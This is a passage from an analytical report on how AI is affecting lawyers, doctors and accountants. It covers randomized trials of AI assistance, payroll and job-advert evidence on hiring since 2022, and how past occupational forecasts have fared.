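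Freidson's account of a profession dividing into ranks describes lawyers best. They all hold the same licence, but partners set the terms, associates work under them, and Brooks's temporary lawyers were at the bottom. The account also fits accountants, if the lower rank includes unlicensed preparers and staff abroad. It fits pharmacists badly, because their pay became more equal as they became employees. It is only half right for doctors. A hierarchy did develop, but companies and insurers now hold much of the power at the top.

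The ranks within medicine also followed gender, which Freidson did not emphasise. Hafferty noted in 1988 that most of the writers comparing countries preferred Freidson's theory. But Elianne Riska found that Finland's municipal health services, where many women doctors worked, looked more proletarian than the rest of medicine. In America, 51.8% of women doctors were employees in 2014, compared with 38.8% of men. Kane attributes the gap partly to women doctors being younger and more often choosing specialties such as paediatrics, in which most doctors are employees.

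The verdict also depends on the unit a researcher studies. Coburn (1994), in *Professionalization and Proletarianization*, studied medicine, nursing and chiropractic together and concluded that doctors were losing control of the division of labour in health care, and that rivalry between the occupations contributed to proletarianization. This is closer to Abbott's competition for tasks than to either original theory, and it also describes what happened between tax preparers and CPAs.

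American social workers were less well protected. They had degrees and a professional association, but in many states the law did not reserve their work for them. Dressel, Waters and colleagues (1988), in *Deprofessionalization, Proletarianization, and Social Welfare Work*, describe how federal programmes in the 1960s opened jobs to people without social work degrees, partly to employ the poor. When money was short in the 1980s, many states lowered the qualifications for welfare jobs and split the work into smaller tasks. Agencies separated checking eligibility for benefits from helping people with their problems, and gave the checking to lower-paid staff and sometimes to computers. The social workers' association responded by campaigning for state licences.

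## Trials of AI on legal, medical and accounting work

Trials give the most direct evidence of how doctors, lawyers and accountants work with software that drafts memos and reads scans. The history of the professions up to 2022 can't show this. In most trials, researchers choose at random who may use AI, and graders mark the results without knowing who had it. The AI in a published trial is usually a year or two old, so current systems would probably do better.

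A forecast depends on whether AI helped with the expert or the inexpert part of a job, because in Autor and Thompson's model, help with one has the opposite effect on pay from help with the other. It also depends on what people did with the time they saved.

### Law students with and without AI

Most people sued by debt collectors in American courts never respond, and the court can then rule for the collector without a hearing. Staff are supposed to check the paperwork before the court grants such a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that compares each file with seven legal requirements and cites the passages behind its recommendations. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that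 take a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

Checking a request for judgment is mostly inexpert work for a lawyer, since it means matching dates, sums and addresses across about 55 pages. Courts still do it badly because they are short of time. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the award in another 10%.

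At four minutes a case, the court spends about 2,000 hours a year on this work, roughly one full-time job. The students who did the audit took 14.1 minutes a case. If AI made their kind of review 25.9% faster, it would take 10.4 minutes a case, or about 5,200 hours a year. The court would need more staff than it has now to review cases that carefully, even with the assistant. Where professionals have been rushing, doing the work more carefully can take up all the time that AI saves.

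Working out a legal rule from several sources and applying it to a client's facts takes considerable expertise, and junior lawyers learn their trade by doing it. In April 2026 Daniel Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a trial of this work with about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft, describes the procedure. Students had 75 minutes to write a memo setting out a rule from five sources, and one of two groups used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups then answered questions about the material and wrote a second memo, applying the rule to a client's case, without AI. Finally, everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo.

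In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, students wrote two memos. The first memos were 50% to 70% better with AI and took less time. The AI group showed no loss of comprehension afterwards, though the researchers had expected one, and it also wrote better second memos. This may not mean that the group reasoned better, because students could consult their first memos while writing the second, and the AI group's first memos were better.

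When everyone in the Minnesota trial revised with AI, weak memos improved and strong ones often got worse. Some of this would probably have happened without AI, because legal grading is inconsistent. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German exam answers. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 18. A memo that got a high grade by luck will tend to get a lower one when it is graded again, even if it is unchanged. The Minnesota trial had no group that revised without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of inconsistent grading.

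Earlier trials suggest that AI made legal analysis faster before it made it better. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students GPT-4 for law school exams, and it helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) tested students on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

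The next trial used two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Michigan Law (2025) reports that 127 students each did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools did especially well on persuasive letters and complaints, which are among the more expert parts of a junior lawyer's job.

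Giving people access to AI may not be enough to improve their work. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam. Students who could use AI did no better than those who could not, unless they first had about ten minutes of training. Compared with access alone, training raised the share of students who used the AI from 26% to 41% and raised grades by 0.27 points. Chen and Bao think the gain came mostly from the extra users. But if it all came from those 15 in every 100 students, each would have gained 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. That seems too large, so either the training probably helped other students too or the estimate is too high.

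Students who finish early can stop, so these trials don't show what a working lawyer would do with the time saved. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (June 2026) described a survey of more than 700 lawyers in which most used AI at work but few of the expected efficiency gains had appeared. One possible reason is that faster work raises expectations, so lawyers take on more of it, as Thomson Reuters' column *AI makes lawyers work more, not less* argues.

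### Diagnosis

The strongest evidence that AI can take over expert medical work comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that enrolled more than 100,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, AI sorted the scans by risk, and only the riskiest went to a second radiologist. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. Results published in early 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

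At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial shows how AI can replace the second reader but not how it would perform alone. The researchers counted readings but did not track how radiologists used the time saved.

In ordinary consultations, AI has helped more when it checked clinicians' work than when they used it to look things up. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The software reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and alerted them to likely mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

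Two older trials gave doctors GPT-4 and let them decide when to use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional references, so the doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than they gave. In a second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors chose treatments and next steps. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 did not clearly save time in either trial.

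### Taking notes

Doctors have taken up AI note-taking much more widely. An AI scribe records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. Writing notes is one of the less expert parts of a doctor's job, although doctors in training learn partly by doing it.

In the largest study, which was observational, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems (*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, JAMA, April 2026). There are also two randomized trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (NEJM AI, 2025) reports on one in which 238 doctors received one of two scribes or neither. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes the other's results for 66 practitioners at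 UW Health in Wisconsin. Researchers have also compared emergency visits (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*) and staged consultations (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*) with and without a scribe.

| Setting | Method | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Staged primary-care visits | Simulation | −69% |
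| 10,336 emergency visits | Comparison of visits with and without a scribe | −28%, or 73 seconds a visit |
| 66 practitioners in Wisconsin | Randomized trial | −22 minutes a day |
| 238 doctors in 14 specialties | Randomized trial | −9.5% with one product, no clear change with the other |
| 8,581 clinicians at five health systems | Comparison of adopters with non-adopters over time | −10%, or 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments |

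The saving was much smaller in working clinics than in the simulation, so forecasters should be cautious about any result from simulated work. Even in the simulation, visits did not become significantly shorter.

In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, scribes reduced total time on the electronic record by 13.4 minutes per eight hours of appointments. This is less than the 16 minutes saved on notes, so a little of that time went to other work in the record. Adopters saw an extra 0.49 patients a week, on top of about 28. If appointments fill a clinician's schedule, the time saved each week equals about 78% of one appointment, however long appointments last. Nearly two-thirds of the saved time therefore seems to have gone to seeing more patients, though the estimate of extra visits is imprecise. Each adopter brought in about $167 more a month. Work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

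The scribes' notes may not be as good as doctors' own. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) describes a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which human notes were better. But with the scribe, the Wisconsin practitioners' notes were no worse, their billing codes were more accurate, and the practitioners reported less exhaustion.

### Bookkeeping

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT conducted the one substantial field study in accounting. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed several hundred thousand transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used a partner company's AI bookkeeping software. Corporate Maldives' *Study Shows AI Boosts Accounting Productivity but Human Oversight Still Key* reports that accountants who used AI handled 55% more clients a week and spent about 8.5% less of their time on data entry. Firms also closed their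 monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, according to CFO Dive.

In accounting, AI took over mostly tasks that need little expertise, such as sorting transactions into categories. MIT Sloan reports that accountants spent the time this saved on talking to clients, forecasting and other work that needs more judgement. Accounting clerks went through a similar change after 1980, when they lost their routine tasks and did more problem-solving.

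The 55% is probably not the effect of AI. The time saved on data entry was 8.5% of the week, and an accountant who spent all of it serving more clients in the same way could take on only about 9% more. Accountants who adopted AI early may already have been busier or better organised, or may have had simpler clients. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes that almost all the surveyed accountants used the partner company's software. Choi and Xie recognised the problem of self-selection, and in *Human + AI in Accounting*, their 2025 registration of a further experiment, they planned to have about 300 accountants do the same tasks with and without AI.

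### AI's work beside a professional's

Some researchers leave out the human user and compare AI's finished work with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval test, by Patwardhan and colleagues, graders from an occupation compare a document by AI with one by an experienced member of that occupation, and choose the better one without knowing which is which. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants and nurses, but not doctors. Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026, according to SuanNi's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA*.

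The most recent scores on the same tasks compare models only with one another, so they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026 with 1866 points. The scale sets a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with it.

GDPval's win rate of 84.9% seems to conflict with *DAYJOB*, in which even the later Opus 5.5 met every requirement in only about 24% of attempts. The results differ mostly because the tests measure different things. GDPval's graders choose the better of two documents, and the better one may still contain a serious mistake. Tidy formatting may also impress the graders, which could explain why early models did much better against professionals on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models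 are reaching expert territory* reports.

Professionals would not get full marks on a strict test either. In LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), human lawyers produced a reliable first draft of a contract 56.7% of the time. The best AI tool scored 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one contract out of 30. Without a human score for comparison, an AI pass rate of 24% is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is worse than the people it might replace. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which AI tools were 6 to 80 times faster than lawyers, so a firm might accept slightly worse drafts if someone checks them.

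Nagl and colleagues gave participants, most of them law students, two hours to write up German exam-style cases, and randomly chose which cases they could use AI for. The answers written with AI scored higher than those written without it. On the same 15 cases, the three best AI systems working alone passed 93% to 100% of the time.

### Who gains most

The trials differ on whether novices or experienced staff gain more. In the legal trials, the weakest students usually gained most. That was true of GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Vincent AI mainly sped up lower-skilled students. In bookkeeping, senior accountants gained more. Stanford GSB reports that they stepped in when the software flagged an answer as uncertain, while junior staff tended to accept even those answers.

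Part of the explanation is that the legal trials didn't compare novices with experts. All the participants were students, and the weaker ones were those with lower marks. AI often wrote a better answer than they would have, so using it raised their grade. In bookkeeping, the software got most transactions right, and the gain depended on noticing the few it got wrong, which takes experience. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers find it hard to evaluate AI's answers on unfamiliar issues, especially junior lawyers. AI can therefore bring a trainee's draft close to a good lawyer's without giving the trainee the judgement to check it, so a firm would still need someone experienced to check the draft.

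Among doctors, those in primary care saved the most time on notes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that doctors in training spent 113.9 fewer minutes on patient records per eight-hour day, but only 37 of them adopted a scribe, so the figure is a weak basis for a forecast.

### What the trials leave out

Lawyers are responsible for any false citations they submit in court, while students in trials of AI lose marks for them. Midwest Frontier AI lists a Colorado lawyer whom the court suspended, lawyers in New York and Iowa who paid fines, and a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who reportedly resigned in 2026 after using AI to catch up on a filing. People who face such penalties will probably check AI's work more slowly than trial participants do, which would reduce the time saved.

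Most trials are also too small to find rare errors. If a tool makes no serious mistake in *n* cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After a trial of 300 memos with no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 serious mistakes a year at a firm that produces 10,000 memos. MASAI is an exception because it was large enough to count the cancers that screening missed.

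Trials also concentrate on work that people can do alone at a desk and graders can mark. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees thought AI could help most with going through large amounts of evidence, and least with courtroom work and defence strategy. Much courtroom and strategy work depends on whether the client trusts the lawyer. The legal trials had no clients, so they can't show whether people would accept advice from a firm that had mostly automated its research.

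Finally, a large gain on one task can be a small gain on a whole job. If a lawyer spends a share *s* of the week on tasks that AI helps with, and productivity on those tasks rises by *g*, the share of the week saved is

*s* × *g* / (1 + *g*)

Suppose drafting takes 30% of a junior lawyer's time and AI doubles productivity at it, a gain within the range that Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found. This would save the lawyer 15% of the week, so a firm with 20 such lawyers could do the same work with 17, or nearly 18% more work with all 20. The choice depends on how much more work clients would buy, which a trial can't show because it ends once the work is graded.

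## Jobs, hiring and pay in the three professions since 2022

If AI lets 17 lawyers do the work of 20, a firm can dismiss three people, leave three vacancies unfilled or take on more clients. Payrolls, tax registers and job adverts give some idea of which option employers have chosen since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. AI's effect is hard to isolate in these data because interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, firms that had hired too many people after the pandemic cut back, and remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad.

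The mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to a report from the Budget Lab at Yale described by Brookings. But, like churn in the census records, this measure can't show who holds the jobs within each occupation.

### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses much more detailed records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

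The large differences were among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with keeping pace, is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. On the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, as did other young workers. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. The youngest workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's chatbot Claude do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, the youngest workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly.

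The 11% fall is also mostly a measure of recruitment, because nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had turned 22 after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Since this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the fall would reduce the total headcount of a typical exposed occupation by only about 1% over three and a half years.

The 19% figure is a poor guide to lawyers and doctors. Few American lawyers and almost no doctors have qualified by 25, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the office jobs with relatively low exposure. Among workers aged 26 to 30, when many lawyers start, employment grew 5 to 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, though only the higher estimate is statistically significant. The 19% figure is more relevant to accountants, who often start at 22.

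### Interest rates, remote work and education

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing of the fall in hiring doesn't fit AI as the cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many employers didn't start using it until later. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, but that these began in 2022, which is early for an effect of AI.

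Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed rose by about 13 points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. They attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves 17 to explain. A correction of overhiring alone should have stopped when employment returned to its old relative level in late 2022, but the fall continued for more than three years.

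Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimated gap at 18 points. That is fairly good evidence against interest rates as the main cause, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software company or a law firm's clients.

Offshoring and remote work are harder to rule out. Young people's employment also fell with AI exposure among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank telling and reception work, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that much of the link between AI and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on payroll data and found that the link remained. The disagreement is unresolved and probably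 comes from the different data they used.

Education makes the most difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. That is plausible, but the pandemic also disrupted the education of the people starting work. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, which include all three professions, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between the more and less exposed. Something other than AI may well be reducing openings for young graduates.

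National surveys agree with the payroll data in some industries but not others. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's data and 2 points in the American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were 23 and 21 points, respectively. In education, health and public administration, the gap was 7 points in ADP's data, while in the survey the most exposed young workers did 25 points better than the least exposed. Brookings also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in the smaller Current Population Survey that unemployment rose less among exposed workers. Hiring of young people has probably weakened in the offices where lawyers and accountants work, but probably not in hospitals. How much of this is due to AI is uncertain.

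### Accountants and legal professionals in Denmark

Danish data allow a comparison of employers that use AI with those that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly tax records of earnings and hours. It covers 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. It compares how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after November 2022, much as the study of telephone operators did for its workers. Users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed. By December 2024 chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The estimates for individual occupations were also close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out moderate effects on lawyers or accountants.

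Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new duties, such as the legal professionals who described writing their organisation's rules for using AI. This may be why so few of the efficiency gains that lawyers expected in Bloomberg Law's survey have appeared.

Jobs for people early in their careers did decline in several of these occupations, including law. But they declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff at these workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so their use could explain at most

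0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14

points of a total fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

This is the best evidence that AI did not cause the early fall in junior hiring, but it has gaps. An employer that stopped recruiting trainees because it expected AI to do their work later would count as a non-adopter if it had not yet encouraged staff to use AI. A law firm could also lose business because its clients had started asking chatbots instead, whether or not the firm used them itself. Bank tellers lost much of their work in a similar way when customers began banking by phone. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small, partly because almost no workers who didn't use AI thought it had affected their earnings. Their records also stop in December 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

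### Lawyers: fewer adverts, more solicitors

Two Bloomberg stories published two days apart in June 2026 gave seemingly contradictory accounts of British white-collar jobs. *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London's Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (2026) reported that one recruitment website had about 80 vacancies for finance analysts in London, down from more than 350 four years earlier. The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reported that adverts for corporate lawyers in the City of London had fallen from the hundreds to fewer than 100. Bloomberg's second story, *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026), found that vacancies in roles exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT's release, fell further just after it, and have risen since the summer of 2024. Tax data also showed more private-sector workers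 in several vulnerable sectors.

The two accounts are compatible because they have different starting points. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, reports that British vacancies peaked in 2022 and have since nearly halved. Any comparison with 2022 therefore includes the end of a hiring boom. Corporate lawyers' work also depends on mergers and share sales, which dropped when interest rates rose. London has had the fastest decline in hiring of any major British city, but *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's UK head does not think AI is the main cause.

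Schlicht found that online job adverts fell by 15% in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. But the industries with the most exposed jobs, such as finance and professional services, had also shifted most to remote work. She concludes that it is too early to attribute the fall to any one cause.

Within law, the clearest difference is between solicitors and their support staff. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) describes an analysis by GenieAI, a legal technology company, in which adverts for paralegals on one large job site fell by 61% between August 2023 and mid-2026. Over the last year they fell by about 21% on all three sites GenieAI checked, three times as fast as British vacancies overall. The number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose by 3.1% in a year to a record 176,440.

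GenieAI sells software that does some of a paralegal's work, so it has an interest in blaming AI for the fall in job adverts. Adverts also fall when fewer people leave their jobs, because employers have fewer posts to refill. But a 61% drop is hard to explain by lower turnover alone, and AI does well at the tasks involved, such as writing first drafts and sorting documents.

The record number of solicitors also offers limited reassurance about current hiring, because solicitors usually need two years of work experience before they qualify. Many of those who joined the profession in early 2026 got their training posts in 2023 or 2024, and a cut in trainee recruitment this year would barely show in the total before 2028. In the United States, the National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4% of the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded.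 Large firms there often recruit students two years before they start, so that rate also partly reflects earlier hiring decisions.

### Accountants: smaller graduate intakes

Accounting firms have cut their graduate intakes more visibly. According to press reports, KPMG's British firm took on 942 graduates in 2024, down from 1,399 the year before. The other Big Four firms cut their British intakes by 6% to 18%. In 2025 Business Insider reported that, according to an internal presentation, PwC's American firm planned to cut entry-level hiring from 3,242 people to 2,197 over three years.

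PwC gave AI as one of its reasons, but these firms had other reasons too. Demand for their consulting work slowed after the pandemic boom, fewer staff were leaving, and the firms were sending more work to their offices in India. A smaller intake in London or New York may mean that work once done by trainees there has moved to software or to trainees in India, and few firms publish figures that would separate the two.

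British job adverts were also about 10% lower in August 2026 than in January 2025, according to data from the job site Indeed cited by Fortune (2026). Adverts for accounting jobs fell by at least 10%, but so did those in retail and manufacturing, and employers were facing higher employment costs. Accounting may therefore have done little worse than average. Adverts for software developers, whose work AI has changed at least as much, rose by 14%, mostly for senior roles and ones directly linked to AI.

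Pay has changed less than hiring in both law and accounting. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, American lawyers' median pay rose from $135,740 in 2022 to $151,160 in 2024, a gain of nearly 4% after inflation. Accountants' median pay rose from $78,000 to $81,680, a loss of 2% to 3% after inflation. Neither change is large enough to attribute to AI, and a median can rise simply because firms hire fewer low-paid beginners.

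### Doctors: more training posts

The number of new American doctors depends mainly on the number of hospital training posts, many of which the federal government helps to fund. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns graduates to these posts, offered 39,205 in 2022 and 43,237 in 2025, an increase of 10%. Hospitals are competing for doctors, including radiologists, and the shortage of radiologists has left some imaging centres with backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review.

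Medicine has not had the fall in entry-level recruitment that has reached accounting, but this does not show that AI has had no effect on medicine. Hospitals plan training posts years ahead and need residents to treat patients now, so recruitment would be slow to fall even if AI were reducing the need for doctors.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025 employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or 4.5%. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, most of them without an announcement. Even five times as many AI cuts would be less than 1.5% of all layoffs and dismissals.

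These counts depend on what companies choose to say. Some may cite AI because investors like it better than weak sales, and others may avoid mentioning it for fear of a backlash. Some give several reasons at once. When the law firm Clifford Chance cut about a tenth of its business services staff in London in 2025, reports cited both its use of AI and its growing use of staff in Poland and India.

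The counts also miss jobs that employers leave unfilled, which account for most of the change in the payroll data. The counts may miss some layoffs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

### Is anything falling faster than office work did?

Office work's share of American jobs fell by 1.5% a year after 1980. The table uses the same formula for changes since 2022. Some rows are counts of people, and others are counts of adverts or recruits, which can change much faster.

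| What changed | Period | Total change | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations, ADP firms | November 2022 to June 2026 | +4% | +1.1% |
| Jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths, ADP firms | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | −3.3% |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs, Denmark | October 2022 to December 2024 | About 8% to 7.4% | −3.6% |
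| Practising solicitors, England and Wales | Year to April 2026 | +3.1% | +3.1% |
| Adverts for paralegals on one British site | August 2023 to June 2026 | −61% | −33% |
| Entry-level recruits at PwC's American firm (planned) | 2025 to 2028 | −32% | −13% |
| Jobs in American film and television | Four years to September 2026 | Nearly a third lost | About −10% |

The figures for lawyers, doctors and accountants include no fall in any of the professions' total headcount. At ADP firms, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew more slowly than total employment, so its share fell, but only by about 0.5% a year, a third of the rate for office work. Hiring and young people's employment have fallen faster.

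In a profession that loses and replaces about 3% of its members a year, cutting recruitment by a third would reduce headcount by only 1% a year, which would be hard to see in a survey for several years.

### Media and the arts

Politano (2026) estimates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American media and arts industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, shrinking at a faster rate than telephone operator employment did between 2000 and 2015. Publishing lost more than 70,000. Media employment had previously fallen this hard only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no recession now.

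Politano thinks the best evidence of AI's influence is that every digital part of the industry is losing jobs while live entertainment is still growing. But the same pattern could result from audiences moving from films and television to videos that people post themselves, a shift that began before generative AI. Hollywood companies have also merged and moved production abroad, and newspapers and magazines had already been losing jobs for decades. Media companies say little about how they use AI, partly because admitting it could weaken their copyrights, so nobody can tell with much confidence how many of the losses are due to each cause.

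Copyright did little to protect musicians' incomes in the industry's previous upheaval. Metallica and the record companies sued Napster, a site where people shared songs for free, and won. But copying was so easy that the price of recorded music still collapsed, and a month of access to nearly all of it now costs about as much as one album did in 2000. Musicians came to rely more on income from concerts.

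## Forecasts of occupational decline and how they have fared

Payroll and job-advert data since 2022 cover too short a period to show how AI will affect an occupation over ten years. Official statisticians, economists and AI researchers have all made forecasts that far ahead, and some are now old enough to check. Official forecasts have sometimes missed fast declines, while the declines predicted in the best-known warnings about automation came late or not at all.

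### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects jobs

Every year the Bureau projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its staff begin with the labour force and the economy as a whole, and use these to project employment in each industry. They then project what share of each industry's jobs an occupation will have. The occupation's employment is

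*E* = Σ *N* × *s*

where *N* is an industry's projected employment, *s* is the occupation's share of it, and the sum covers all industries.

AI can affect either part. If software lets law firms do the same work with fewer paralegals, *s* falls. If it makes legal advice cheaper and clients buy more, *N* rises.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases most of its employment projections on past trends because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It departs from a trend only when it has convincing evidence of a change. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau defends the assumption about pace as generally sound, partly because employers take time to work out how to use a new technology, but concedes that AI might speed up technological progress.

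The Bureau's example of a justified departure is photographic process workers, who developed and printed film. In the early 2000s digital cameras were about to replace most film cameras, but employment figures did not yet show a decline. The Bureau projected that the occupation would shrink by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), an article in the Bureau's journal, reports that employment fell from 86,300 to 28,800, and then to 9,200 by 2023.

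The Bureau correctly projected a decline but badly underestimated its size. Employment fell 67%, nearly three times the projection. The annual rate of decline was 11.0%, compared with a projected 2.7%, and about twice the rate for telephone operators after 2000. The evidence in this case was unusually clear, because digital cameras were already on sale and did the same job as film.

The article contrasts this with truck drivers. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving lorries to displace them, but the Bureau thought regulation and safety concerns would delay the change and did not change its projections. The number of drivers of heavy lorries rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

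### How accurate the projections have been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has forecast total employment well. Its 2016–26 edition projected 167.6 million jobs in 2026, according to one of its tables, and the economy already had 170.3 million in 2025. The difference is less than 2%, despite an unforeseen pandemic.

Its record on single occupations is more mixed. It failed to predict the fall in the number of bank tellers, and the 2025 article still describes smartphones as a technology that changed many workplaces but probably put few people out of work. That description is hard to reconcile with the evidence on mobile banking and bank branches.

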